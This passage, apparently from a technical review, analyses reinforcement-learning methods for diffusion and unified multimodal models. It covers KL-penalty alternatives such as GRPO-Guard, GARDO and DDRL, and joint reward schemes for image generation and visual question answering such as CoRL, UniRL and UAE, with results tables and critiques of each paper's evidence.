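$$\log\hat\rho=\sigma_t\sqrt{h}\left(\log\rho+\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2h}\right)=-\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon$$

The result is centred on zero and no longer depends directly on the noise level, so one clipping limit can suit every step. A second correction divides each step's loss by the step size, *h*. Together, the corrections cut the variation in gradient size between steps from about 20-fold to 2.5-fold. Similar shares of ratios then crossed the upper and lower clipping limits.

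None of the runs below used a KL penalty. The "gold score" averages HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, each divided by the untrained model's score, so a value below 1 means quality fell.

| Base model and reward | Method | Trained score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| | GRPO-Guard | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, text | Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.88 |
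| | GRPO-Guard | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 23.1 | 1.16 |
| | GRPO-Guard | 23.3 | 1.20 |
| FLUX, GenEval | DanceGRPO | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| | GRPO-Guard | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| FLUX, text | DanceGRPO | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| | GRPO-Guard | 0.89 | 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard kept nearly all of the trained score and improved the gold score in every case. However, quality still fell by 11% with Stable Diffusion on the GenEval task. Correcting the ratio makes clipping work as intended, but it doesn't penalize the loss of qualities outside the reward. UniGRPO uses the same ratio correction and still needed its velocity penalty.

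The gold score can also fail to reflect flaws in the images. Training with Flow-GRPO on PickScore raised the gold score, but produced nearly identical faces across random seeds and distorted bodies. GRPO-Guard's images had more varied faces and realistic proportions.

### Penalising only the doubtful scores

He and colleagues argue that a penalty is needed only where the reward is wrong. GARDO therefore compares each image's reward with scores from two other models, ImageReward and an aesthetic model, to find images whose reward is suspiciously high. It converts each score into a win rate within the batch, then calculates an image's uncertainty as its win rate on the training reward minus its average win rate on the other two.

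Suppose an image beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 30% on ImageReward and 20% on aesthetics. Its uncertainty is 0.95 minus the average of the other two, 0.25, which gives 0.70, so its high reward is doubtful. GARDO applies the KL penalty to the most uncertain 10% of images and trains on the rest using the reward alone. The share rises or falls slightly when the average uncertainty moves outside its recent range.

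GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model whenever the KL penalty passes a threshold, or after 100 updates if it doesn't. This prevents an outdated reference from holding back training. However, the penalty then limits how fast the model drifts but not how far it can end up from the original model. Over 2,000 updates, GARDO replaces the reference about 20 times or more.

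A third part of GARDO protects variety among the generated images. It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with features from the vision model DINOv3. It doesn't change negative advantages, so the model isn't rewarded for drawing strange but bad pictures.

The table gives results after 2,000 steps of GenEval training on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The diversity score measures how much the images generated for one prompt differ from each other.

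| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, no penalty, no division by standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| The same with a penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity part | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO learned as fast as GRPO trained without a penalty and avoided most of the damage. Its HPSv3 score still fell below the untrained model's, whereas training with the ordinary penalty raised that score. He et al. also cite gains on ImageReward and aesthetics as evidence of generalisation, but those two models were used to choose which images to penalise, so HPSv3 is the fairer test.

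The two scorers help more as a check than as extra rewards. When text accuracy made up 80% of the reward and each scorer 10%, the model learned to write text much more slowly than with GARDO.

GARDO's selective penalty also works with DiffusionNFT, the forward-process method. After 400 steps, an ordinary penalty held GenEval to 0.72, while GARDO reached 0.95 with an HPSv3 score of 12.17. GARDO preserved diversity less well here, though. Diversity fell from 21.8 to 14.6, only a little above the 11.8 of the run without a penalty.

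### Anchoring to data instead of a reference model

The KL penalty compares the trained model with the reference model on the trained model's half-finished images. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, argue that this comparison is unreliable because the reference model's prediction is a poor guide when those images are unlike anything in its training data. Many small differences between the two models can also add up to a large one over the steps.

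A stable KL divergence does not guarantee stable quality. In a test on the video model Cosmos2.5 with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1), the measured divergence levelled off halfway through training, but noisy textures still appeared in later videos.

Their method, data-regularised diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL), takes finished examples from a dataset and trains on them alongside the model's own samples. It adds noise to an example and trains the network to predict that noise, as in ordinary diffusion training. In simplified form, the loss for one step is

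$$\lVert\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t,t)-\epsilon\rVert^2-\frac{\hat A}{\beta}\,\log p_\theta(x_{t-h}\mid x_t)$$

The first term uses the noisy example *x̃*, where ε is the added noise and ε_θ is the network's prediction of it. The second term uses an image the model generated and that image's advantage, so a smaller β gives the reward more influence.

DDRL reverses the direction of the usual KL divergence. The usual penalty averages over images the current model generates, so it leaves out any kind of image the model has stopped generating. DDRL averages over the data instead, so the loss rises if the model forgets how to generate those images. Ye and colleagues prove that the optimum of their full objective is the data distribution reweighted by *e*^(r/β). The practical version omits a reward transformation used in the proof, so the result doesn't strictly apply to it.

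For images, DDRL was used to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text, with pictures the model had generated before this training as the data. Text accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.82, slightly below the 0.85 that Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO reached. But people preferred DDRL's images, and its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 22 percentage points against Flow-GRPO and 53 against DanceGRPO. The other two methods tended to simplify the scene and fill its middle with large lettering.

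Most of the evidence comes from video, where the team used about a million GPU hours and collected roughly 9,600 blind votes from 15 researchers. DDRL beat the untrained model in all eight combinations of model size, reward and task, by 4 to 23 points, and beat Flow-GRPO by 4 to 13. DanceGRPO often earned higher rewards than DDRL, but voters liked its videos less.

DDRL needs no reference model in memory during training. Its basic version still runs the network about twice as often as a method with no penalty, because it adds a data example at every trained step. Using only one example per sampled video removes nearly all of the extra computation. Over 256 iterations, this lighter version reached a similar reward to the basic one for videos made from text (0.636 against 0.627) but a lower reward for videos made from an image (0.143 against 0.180).

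A rise in the data loss can also serve as a warning. Ye and colleagues found that when the loss had risen by more than 10%, the model's outputs were mostly exploiting the reward.

### Speed and final reward compared

Four of the teams used text rendering on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so it allows the closest comparison. Their test prompts and training set-ups differ, so the ImageReward scores are comparable only within a row.

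| Limit on drift | Training steps | Text accuracy | ImageReward before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (He and colleagues) | 600 | 0.93 | 0.83 → 0.61 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 (He and colleagues) | 600 | 0.86 | 0.83 → 0.90 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.04 (Flow-GRPO) | Longer than without it | 0.92 | 0.87 → 0.95 |
| GRPO-Guard | 480 | 0.93 | 1.06 → 1.06 |
| GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 0.83 → 0.92 |
| DDRL | – | 0.82 | 1.13 → 1.14 |

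The ordinary penalty mainly slows training, since Flow-GRPO eventually reached almost the same accuracy with it as without it. GRPO-Guard and GARDO avoid most of that delay. GRPO-Guard is simpler because it needs no extra scorers, but its weaker result on GenEval suggests that it protects quality less reliably when the reward doesn't measure quality. DDRL lost some text accuracy, and its advantage is clearer in human votes than in ImageReward.

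### The case for training without a penalty

A better reward could make the penalty unnecessary. In AlphaGRPO, Huang and colleagues set the KL weights for both text and images to zero and relied on a reward built from specific questions about content and quality. Removing the penalty avoids the delay it causes and lets the model learn to do things the reference model rarely does.

The results on benchmarks outside the training data show no general decline. At 512-by-512 resolution, training on refinement raised Bagel's DPG-Bench score from 85.0 to 86.3. At 1024-by-1024, its WISE score with reasoning went from 0.70 to 0.71, and training on ordinary prompts with reasoning gave 0.69. The main experiments vary the reward but not the penalty, so they can't show whether a small penalty would have helped.

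Flow-GRPO's results make the choice plausible for image quality. The penalty mattered most for quality when the reward didn't measure it, and AlphaGRPO's questions cover both quality and content. Losing variety is a greater risk. When Flow-GRPO used PickScore as the reward without a penalty, image quality held up but the images for each prompt became nearly identical. AlphaGRPO also scores each image separately, so its reward wouldn't penalise a model for producing the same good image every time.

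Jiang, Si and colleagues also omit the penalty in the first stage of co-reinforcement learning (CoRL), their method for training Janus-Pro. Drift can do more harm in Janus-Pro because it uses the same transformer to generate images and answer questions.

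## Can one model be rewarded for answering questions and for drawing in the same run?

Rewarding a shared transformer's answers in the same run as its images can stop image training from damaging those answers. Jiang, Si and colleagues tried this on the smaller Janus-Pro, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They first compared joint training with three alternatives in a pilot study, then based CoRL on the result.

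### The pilot

The pilot used 16,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned images. Each photograph came with a caption, which served as the drawing prompt, and a question with a known answer. The generation reward was the CLIP score, and the understanding reward checked whether the answer was correct and in the required format. The researchers compared four regimes:

- Separate training produced one copy of the model trained only to draw and another trained only to answer.
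- Merging combined the weights of those two copies into one model.
- Alternation switched a single model between the two tasks on a schedule.
- Joint training worked on both tasks at once.

In the table, the drawing score is the average of GenEval and DPG-Bench, and the answering score is an average over understanding benchmarks. Both are out of 100.

| Training | Drawing | Answering |
|---|---|---|
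| None (Janus-Pro) | 77.8 | 38.1 |
| Drawing only | 78.4 | 36.1 |
| Answering only | 77.1 | 41.0 |
| Both separately, then merged | 78.4 | 39.1 |
| Alternating | 77.9 | 40.1 |
| Joint | 79.1 | 41.5 |

Training only on drawing raised the drawing score by 0.6 points and lowered the answering score by 2.0. Training only on answering raised the answering score by more, but lowered the drawing score by 0.7 points. Joint training gave the highest scores for both drawing and answering.

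The jointly trained model beat the better specialist by only 0.7 points on drawing and 0.5 on answering, which could be chance. The pilot is therefore better evidence that joint training avoids harm than that one skill helps the other. The lack of harm isn't surprising, because under joint training an update that makes the answers worse lowers the reward. Alternation may also have been at a disadvantage, because if it took as many total steps as joint training, each task got only half of them.

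Jiang and colleagues call the advantages of joint training "comprehensive" in their paper, but their NeurIPS slides describe them more modestly as average advantages. They attribute some of the weak progress in drawing to the CLIP score, because it misses fine detail, and they replaced it in the full method.

### CoRL's reward and its two stages

The reward in CoRL's joint stage is

$$R=R_{\text{cycle}}+R_{\text{match}}+0.8\,(R_{\text{accuracy}}+R_{\text{format}})$$

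The first two terms score the image. The cycle-consistency reward compares it with the original photograph and with the prompt:

$$R_{\text{cycle}}=1-\text{LPIPS}+\text{SPICE}$$

LPIPS measures how different the generated image looks from the photograph, patch by patch. For the other comparison, the captioning model BLIP describes the generated image, and SPICE scores how well the meaning of that description matches the prompt. As a side effect, the LPIPS term gives higher rewards to images that resemble the particular photograph in the dataset, even though many other good pictures would fit a training prompt like "a girl eating a carrot".

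The matching reward uses Janus-Pro's own vectors for the image and the prompt. It finds the most similar prompt token for each image token and averages the similarities. It then does the same from prompt to image and takes the mean of the two averages. With the rest of CoRL unchanged, the GenEval score was 76.2 with the cycle reward alone, 74.1 with the matching reward alone, and 77.3 with both.

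The last two terms score the answer. Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Format is 1 if the model puts its reasoning and its final answer inside the required tags.

The joint stage uses 22,000 samples, each with a photograph, a drawing prompt and a question about the photograph. For each sample, the model draws eight images from the prompt and writes eight answers to the question. The trainer pairs them in order, the first image with the first answer and so on. Each pair gets one total reward, and GRPO compares the eight totals.

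In the second stage, Jiang and colleagues train separate models for drawing, multiple-choice answers and open-ended answers, each starting from the joint model. They use groups of 16 and a lower learning rate, and bring back the KL penalty, with β = 0.02. The question sets now include geometry, science and tables of figures. For benchmarks that mix the question formats, they merge the two answering models. The final scores for drawing and answering therefore probably come from different sets of weights, although the paper calls them all ULM-R1.

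### What joint training contributed

After both stages, GenEval rose from 0.73 to 0.77, MMMU from 36.3 to 42.3, and WeMath, a test of visual mathematics, from 5.9 to 21.1. Jiang and colleagues report that average scores rose by 7% on three drawing benchmarks and 23% on nine understanding benchmarks. These are relative increases, equal to about 4 and 8 points.

The trained model scored higher than the untrained 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on MMMU (42.3 to 41.0) but lower on GenEval (0.77 to 0.80). Some of the gain in mathematics probably comes from learning to write out the working. In one example, the original model answered a multiple-choice question about a circle's circumference with just a letter, which was wrong, while the trained model calculated 2π × 5 and chose correctly.

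The ablation separates the stages. GenEval is out of 100 here, and LogicVista tests logical reasoning about images.

| Training | GenEval | MMMU | WeMath | LogicVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 36.3 | 5.9 | 23.9 |
| Separate stage only | 75.1 | 39.6 | 15.8 | 29.5 |
| Joint stage only | 75.9 | 40.3 | 14.0 | 30.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 72.8 | 41.0 | 18.0 | 27.9 |
| Supervised, then separate | 74.5 | 41.8 | 22.5 | 35.9 |
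| Joint, then separate (CoRL) | 77.3 | 42.3 | 21.1 | 34.5 |

The joint stage accounted for 2.9 of the 4.3 points gained on GenEval, 4.0 of the 6.0 on MMMU and 8.1 of the 15.2 on WeMath. This is the clearest result for a single model, since one set of weights improved at both image generation and question answering.

But separate training did almost as well. The joint stage led it by 0.8 points on GenEval and 0.7 on MMMU, and trailed it by 1.8 on WeMath. These differences are hard to interpret because the two stages used different data, group sizes, learning rates and KL penalties. The pilot is the fairer comparison because it used the same data and rewards throughout, and its differences were about as small.

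Jiang and colleagues point instead to the larger gap between full CoRL and the separate stage alone, which is 2.2 points on GenEval and 5.3 on WeMath. However, CoRL had an extra stage of training. A fair comparison would use separate reinforcement learning in both stages, but the ablation doesn't include this. The closest alternative it includes is supervised fine-tuning followed by the separate stage. This beat CoRL on WeMath and LogicVista and came within half a point on MMMU, so a joint first stage wasn't necessary for the gains in answering. For drawing, CoRL led by 2.8 points. Supervised fine-tuning didn't improve drawing, so this lead could come from two stages of image rewards rather than from training the two skills together.

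### Sharing credit between unrelated outputs

CoRL's pairing also makes the joint stage less efficient than it could be. In AlphaGRPO, Huang and colleagues have the model write text and then draw an image that depends on it, so it makes sense for both to share an advantage. In CoRL, the answer concerns a photograph and the image comes from a separate prompt. Neither affects the other, but each is rewarded or penalized for both. Jiang and colleagues did not measure the resulting loss of efficiency, but it can be calculated from their formula.

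Suppose four images receive rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. All four answers have the right format, but only the second and fourth are correct. After weighting, each correct answer contributes 1.6 and each incorrect answer contributes 0.8.

| Pair | Image reward | Weighted answer reward | Shared advantage | Advantage from the image alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.28 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.39 | 0.45 |
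| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −1.39 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.28 | −1.34 |

GRPO would make the best image less likely because that image is paired with a wrong answer, and the worst image more likely because it is paired with a right one.

Over many groups these mistakes mostly cancel out, because a good image is as likely as a bad one to be paired with a wrong answer. The pairing therefore adds variance to the image gradient but hardly any bias. The cancellation is incomplete because GRPO divides by a standard deviation that depends on both rewards, so the size of the image update depends partly on how much the answers differ.

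If the two rewards are independent, with standard deviations σ_image and σ_answer within the group, and λ is the weight on the answer, the correlation between the shared advantage and the image reward is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{image}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{image}}^2+\lambda^2\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}}$$

With equal spreads and λ = 0.8, the combined advantage has a correlation of 1/√1.64, or about 0.78, with the image reward and about 0.62 with the answer reward. Squaring 0.78 gives 0.61, so about 39% of the variation in an image's advantage is noise from the answers. To get updates as reliable as those from separate rewards, the trainer would need roughly 1.6 times as many samples for images and 2.6 times as many for answers.

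Assuming equal spreads is optimistic, because the accuracy reward can vary much more than the image rewards. If half the answers are correct, the accuracy reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, or 0.4 after weighting. If the image rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, their correlation with the advantage drops to 0.24, and an image update needs about 17 times as many samples to be as reliable as it would be without the accuracy reward. When all eight answers get the same score, the accuracy reward adds no noise.

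The remedy is to calculate one advantage by comparing the images with each other and another by comparing the answers, then apply the first only to image tokens and the second only to answer tokens. A weight can still set how much each task counts. Normalising the rewards separately and then adding them, as GDPO does, would balance their scales but leave the noise, because each image's advantage would still include the score of the answer paired with it.

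Jiang and colleagues argue that ranking the outputs together lets the tasks share reward signals and reduces imbalance between them. The prompt and the question often concern the same scene, so a difficult scene could lower both rewards, but subtracting the group mean removes this effect because it is the same for all eight pairs. The joint stage still improved both skills, which suggests that the noise slowed training without preventing it. Computing separate advantages for the two tasks might have achieved the same gains with fewer samples.

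### UniRL: questions about the model's own images

*UniRL* (Mao, Yang and Shou, 2025) avoids unrelated pairs by asking the model about the pictures it has just drawn, so training needs no outside images. For the prompt "a photo of three vases", the model draws a group of images and answers the question "How many items in this image?" for each one. The reward gives one point for "three" and one for "vase".

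Mao and colleagues tested the method on two unified models, Show-o and Janus, the predecessor of Janus-Pro. Show-o uses the same kind of image token for drawing and for reading images, so gradients from the answer can flow back into the drawing process if a smooth approximation replaces the discrete choice of tokens. Janus reads images through a separate encoder, which breaks this path. For Janus, they used separate objectives for the image tokens and the answer tokens, so a score affects each task through its own loss.

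The update differs from standard GRPO. It weights each output by

$$w_k=\frac{e^{\alpha(r_k-\bar r)}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha(r_j-\bar r)}}$$

where *r̄* is the group's mean reward. With α = 1, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give weights of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. No weight is negative, so training imitates good outputs more strongly than bad ones but never pushes directly against the bad ones.

The reward can also be lower for an accurate answer than for a wrong one. If the model draws two vases when the prompt asked for three, the answer "two vases" correctly describes the picture but earns one point, while "three vases" earns two.

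#### Measuring the imbalance

Mao and colleagues also measure how often a model can both draw something and answer a question about it. They use two conditional accuracies:

$$\text{Acc}(\text{answer}\mid\text{image})=\frac{N_{\text{both}}}{N_{\text{image}}},\qquad \text{Acc}(\text{image}\mid\text{answer})=\frac{N_{\text{both}}}{N_{\text{answer}}}$$

Suppose a model draws 60 of 100 cases correctly, answers 70 correctly and gets both right in 50. The first measure, the share of correctly drawn cases that it also answers correctly, is 83%. The second, the share of correctly answered cases that it also draws correctly, is 71%. In practice, the two measures use different images. For the first, the model answers questions about its own correct drawings. For the second, it answers questions about other models' images and, where it answers correctly, draws an image from the same prompt.

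| Model | GenEval | Answering | Answer right, given a correct image | Image right, given a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o | 60% | 71% | 83% | 70% |
| Show-o with UniRL | 71% | 79% | 93% | 81% |
| Janus | 60% | 84% | 67% | 68% |
| Janus with UniRL | 65% | 88% | 76% | 74% |

All four measures improved for both models, and Mao and colleagues conclude that their method reduces the imbalance. But a conditional accuracy also rises when a model gets better at one task. Show-o's accuracy at drawing what it could answer rose by 11 points, the same as its GenEval score. For Janus, the two rose by 6 and 5 points. These gains are consistent with better drawing in general, without any closer link between drawing and answering. The gap between Show-o's two conditional accuracies also shrank only from 13 points to 12.

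The gains in answering were narrow. The test questions had the same form as the training questions and covered only basic features such as number, colour and position. On broader tests, Show-o's scores fell slightly, from 26.7 to 25.9 on MMMU and from 79.8 to 78.1 on POPE, which checks whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the simple training questions. Even among the basic skills, Janus's accuracy at counting objects in other models' images fell from 92% to 83%.

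Reinforcement learning protected answering better than supervised fine-tuning on the same self-generated images. Supervised training raised Show-o's GenEval score further, to 77%, but lowered its answering score to 67%. Its accuracy at naming a single object fell from 99% to 8% because the model had memorised the training objects. On Janus, supervised training was unstable and failed.

### Larger models

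*LVRPO* (Mo and Yun, 2026) applied GRPO to the much larger Bagel. The model produces eight outputs for each prompt, which can be text, images or edits. Because all eight respond to the same prompt, CoRL's pairing problem doesn't arise.

Three rewards contribute to each output's advantage. The first, with a weight of 1, measures how well the image matches the prompt, using SigLIP 2, a frozen pair of image and text encoders. The second, with a weight of 0.5, is the share of checkable requirements, such as the number of objects, that the output meets. The third, also with a weight of 0.5, is a separate vision-language model's confidence that the image agrees with a relevant fact.

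After 5,000 steps, GenEval had risen from 0.82 to 0.91 and WISE from 0.70 to 0.85. On the understanding benchmarks, MMMU rose from 55.3 to 58.1 and MMBench from 85.0 to 87.2. Both skills improved in a larger model than CoRL's, but three problems make it hard to attribute the gains to joint rewards.

Mo and Yun list 200,000 visual reasoning problems in LVRPO's training data, but they define no reward for a correct answer. The first and third rewards score images, and the second checks rules such as text formatting. Unlike CoRL, LVRPO therefore doesn't clearly combine an understanding reward with a generation reward.

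The training data could also explain some of the gains. Besides the prompts for reinforcement learning, Mo and Yun list about 4 million instruction-tuning examples for understanding and 4 million synthetic images for generation. Their main comparison is with the original Bagel, so it can't separate the effect of GRPO from that of the extra data. MathVista, one source of the reasoning problems, is also a test set, so its rise from 73.1 to 76.2 is unreliable.

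Mo and Yun's description of their model is also inconsistent. They say they start from Bagel, but describe eight expert networks with a router and the Llama 3 tokeniser. Bagel has two fixed copies of Qwen2.5 and no such router. This makes it less certain that the before and after scores come from the same design.

One ablation does bear on the balance between the skills. Without the factual reward, the MMMU score was 4.2% lower than with the full method. Mo and Yun don't specify whether that is a relative drop or percentage points, so we can't tell from this result whether the other two rewards damage understanding or just fail to improve it. A relative drop would put the score at about 55.7, close to the original Bagel's. A drop in percentage points would put it at 53.9, which would mean that training on the other two rewards had damaged understanding.

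In shorter tests at other sizes, a model with 1.3 billion parameters learned to include the requested objects but struggled with counting and position. One with 13 billion reached 0.92 on GenEval in under 2,000 steps. These tests tracked only drawing, so they don't show whether it is easier to improve both skills at once in a larger model.

Other recent methods often combine tasks without rewarding both drawing and correct answers. *UniGen-1.5* trains image generation and image editing together, using shared reward models that can score both because both tasks produce images. It reaches 0.89 on GenEval. R3 has a model draw, examine the result and draw again to ease the trade-off between understanding and generation, but Liu, Ye and colleagues note that its developers tested it on prompts specific to each benchmark. Ma, Wei and colleagues write in their survey that MMaDA's UniGRPO trains understanding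 and generation at the same time. They also list UniRL-Zero, which is separate from UniRL, for tasks that need a language model and a diffusion model to work closely together.

*COOPER* (2025) trains a unified model for spatial reasoning, but GRPO rewards only the text, so it can't directly improve the images the model draws while reasoning. For future work, the paper proposes adding image rewards to the same GRPO run.

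## Can a model's understanding and its drawing supply rewards for each other?

Describing an image and drawing one are roughly opposite tasks, so a model can use each to check the other. If the model describes a photograph completely, it should be able to redraw the photograph from that description. If it draws a prompt correctly, it should be able to recover the prompt from the picture. CoRL used redrawing as one term in a larger reward. Other methods build most or all of the reward from such checks, which reduces the need for labelled answers and outside judges.

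### Redrawing an image from its caption

An auto-encoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. In *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders*, Yan, Lin and colleagues treat a unified model as an auto-encoder that compresses its input into a caption. They call the model UAE and the training method Unified-GRPO, which is unrelated to the two methods named UniGRPO.

The model reads an image *x* and writes a group of captions. The generator draws a new image *x̃* from each caption, and a frozen CLIP encoder *f* turns the original and the new image into vectors. The reward is their cosine similarity:

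$$R=\cos\big(f(x),\,f(\tilde x)\big)$$

One of the paper's examples is a photograph of a small black dog in a yellow beanie and glasses. If a caption leaves out the glasses, the redrawn dog will probably lack them and the caption will get a lower reward than the other captions. GRPO then makes the fuller captions more likely. Unified-GRPO's reward includes neither VQA accuracy nor human preference, although Liu and colleagues' survey of GRPO describes it as optimising both.

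In the version based on UniWorld, GRPO updates only the language model and leaves the image generator and vision encoder frozen. Drawing can still improve because the generator works from the language model's internal representation of the prompt. In the version based on Janus-Pro, one transformer both writes the caption and draws the image, so an update can change both skills directly.

According to the supplement to *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders*, training used 1,000 photographs and some synthetic images, with four samples per group. The KL weight was one millionth, so the penalty did almost nothing to keep the model near its starting point. When the researchers also trained the vision encoder, redrawn images lost important objects, such as two pumpkins and a candle.

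#### Gains in drawing

The last column of the table gives the similarity between original and redrawn images, averaged over four image encoders, one of which is CLIP.

| Model | MMBench | MMMU | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniWorld | 83.5 | 58.6 | 84.0 | 81.2 | 79.0 |
| UniWorld with Unified-GRPO | 84.8 | 58.2 | 89.0 | 86.4 | 86.1 |
| Janus-Pro | 79.2 | 41.0 | 80.0 | 84.2 | 82.8 |
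| Janus-Pro with Unified-GRPO | 80.3 | 41.6 | 84.3 | 88.9 | 89.1 |

Both models drew better, but their understanding scores barely improved. Yan and colleagues attribute the small gains to the generators, which can redraw a good caption imperfectly and so lower its reward.

The UniWorld rows are harder to interpret than they look because an earlier version of the work trained much more of the model. *Can Understanding and Generation Truly Benefit Together* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) first trained the generator on 700,000 images with long captions, then trained it and the language model together to redraw images. It then applied GRPO to the language model with the generator frozen, and finally to the generator with the language model frozen. The final model had the same GenEval and redrawing scores as the trained UniWorld model in the later paper.

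That earlier model also combined a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, whereas the original UniWorld-V1 combines the 7-billion-parameter version with FLUX. The five-point rise on GenEval may therefore come from the different generator and its extra training, as well as from GRPO on the language model. The supplement gives the trained model's DPG-Bench score as 84.7, not 86.4. In the Janus-Pro rows, the generator stays the same and the gains are similar in size.

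#### Gains and losses in understanding

On MMT-Bench, which scores understanding by skill, the total rose only from 56.3 for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL to 56.5 after training, but individual skills changed much more. Locating objects improved by 7.0 points and pixel-level perception by 5.8. Reading text (OCR) fell by 6.2 points, document understanding by 11.6 and image retrieval by 6.2.

Yan and colleagues stress ten subtasks of fine-grained perception, where average accuracy rose from 32.5% to 56.9%. Small-object detection rose from 5% to 45%, and recognising the same person in different pictures rose from 15% to 75%. But random guessing would average about 36% on these subtasks, so the untrained model did worse than chance. It may have misread the answer format or favoured the wrong options, and training could have fixed that without improving its perception. The scores before and after training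 are also consistent with tests of 20 questions or fewer per subtask, while other models' scores in the same comparison imply up to 200.

The captions are better evidence that the model learned to detect more in an image. They grew longer and more specific during training, although the reward had no explicit term for length. Four commercial language models judged the captions and preferred the trained model's to the untrained model's in 76% of comparisons on average, with individual rates from 63% to 99%. However, the judges' instructions favoured rich detail, which suits the trained model's longer captions.

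#### Why reading got worse

Yan and colleagues attribute the loss in reading to the generator, a Stable Diffusion 3 model that renders text poorly. Suppose a photograph contains a sign that reads "LONDON", and one caption transcribes the word while another just mentions a sign. If the generator garbles the letters either way, the two redrawings get nearly the same similarity score, so the correct transcription gets little or no extra reward, even though the training instruction asks for it. A caption can therefore help the model redraw a scene without preserving its text, and with such a small KL weight, the model can get worse at reading text.

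To test this, they replaced the generator with Qwen-Image, which renders text well:

| Language model | OCR | Document understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| Trained with Stable Diffusion 3 | 68.8 | 58.4 |
| Trained with Qwen-Image | 75.9 | 70.5 |

The losses disappeared, which supports the explanation, but Qwen-Image is a stronger generator in other ways too, so the swap doesn't completely isolate the effect of text rendering. With the swap, reading improved by less than a point over the untrained model. The CLIP reward may be partly responsible for the small gain, because a page of correct small print and a page of similar-looking nonsense could have almost the same CLIP vector. Poor text rendering is also unlikely to explain the drop in image retrieval, which the test with Qwen-Image did not cover.

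### Describing an image that doesn't exist yet

Redrawing a photograph rewards a model for noticing what is there, but not for working out what would happen next. *ReasonUni* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the result of an edit as the target instead of the original image. For example, the model is given an image of a glass of water and an instruction to put a seltzer tablet in it. It has to describe the scene afterwards, with the tablet dissolving and bubbles rising, and then draw that scene from the description alone. The reward is based on comparing the drawing with the target image, which comes from an editing dataset.

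The comparison uses the image tokens' vectors without decoding them into a picture. It averages the vectors over the whole image before taking the cosine similarity, which could hide layout errors. Wu and colleagues argue that each vector carries some information about position, because the encoder mixes it in before producing the tokens.

Their method, TreeGRPO, branches and assigns credit as DualGRPO does, but uses descriptions instead of plans. Both updates apply to the same model, X-Omni, whose transformer produces text and image tokens.

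Wu and colleagues also retrained X-Omni with UAE's method, starting from checkpoints taken before and after X-Omni's own reinforcement learning. CV-Bench tests visual perception, and GenEval++ uses prompts with three or more objects.

| Starting point and training | MMBench | CV-Bench | DPG-Bench | WISE | GenEval++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.4 | 68.0 | 65.3 | 24 | 7.5 |
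| + UAE | 74.4 | 67.1 | 72.6 | 24 | 6.4 |
| + UAE on ReasonUni's data | 75.3 | 66.9 | 65.5 | 26 | 6.4 |
| + ReasonUni | 75.6 | 68.9 | 78.6 | 37 | 23.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.3 | 68.3 | 82.3 | 45 | 40.0 |
| + UAE | 75.4 | 68.1 | 83.3 | 43 | 38.6 |
| + ReasonUni | 76.0 | 70.0 | 83.6 | 48 | 46.8 |

UAE's benefits were much less consistent here than in its own paper. It raised scores on DPG-Bench, whose long prompts resemble detailed captions, but slightly lowered them on GenEval++ and CV-Bench from both starting points. The two teams share several members, so a careless reimplementation seems unlikely.

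ReasonUni improved every score. From the later checkpoint, it also raised logical reasoning on MMBench by 6.8 points, twice UAE's gain, and improved all 12 understanding benchmarks, some by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. Training UAE on the same data didn't close the gap, so the data alone can't explain it. But the two methods still differ in task, reward and sampling scheme all at once. The target images also matter, because they supply knowledge the model may have lacked about the results of edits.

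### Recovering the prompt from the picture

Redrawing starts from an image. A model can also start from a prompt, draw it, and then check how well the picture predicts the prompt. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, use this check as the whole reward in a method called GvU. For a prompt with tokens *T*₁ to *T*_L and a generated image *I*, the reward is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

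$$R=\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{L}p(T_j\mid I,\,T_1,\dots,T_{j-1})\Big)^{1/L}$$

Suppose the prompt is "three red birds" and each word is one token. If the picture shows two red birds, the model might give the words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, for a reward of 0.43. With three birds in the picture, the probability of "three" might rise to 0.6 and the reward to 0.62. A word whose probability doesn't depend on the picture multiplies every reward in the group by the same factor, and dividing by the standard deviation removes that factor.

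Pan and colleagues call the reward token-level because it scores each word of the prompt. GRPO still receives one number per image, so the method doesn't identify which part of the image was wrong.

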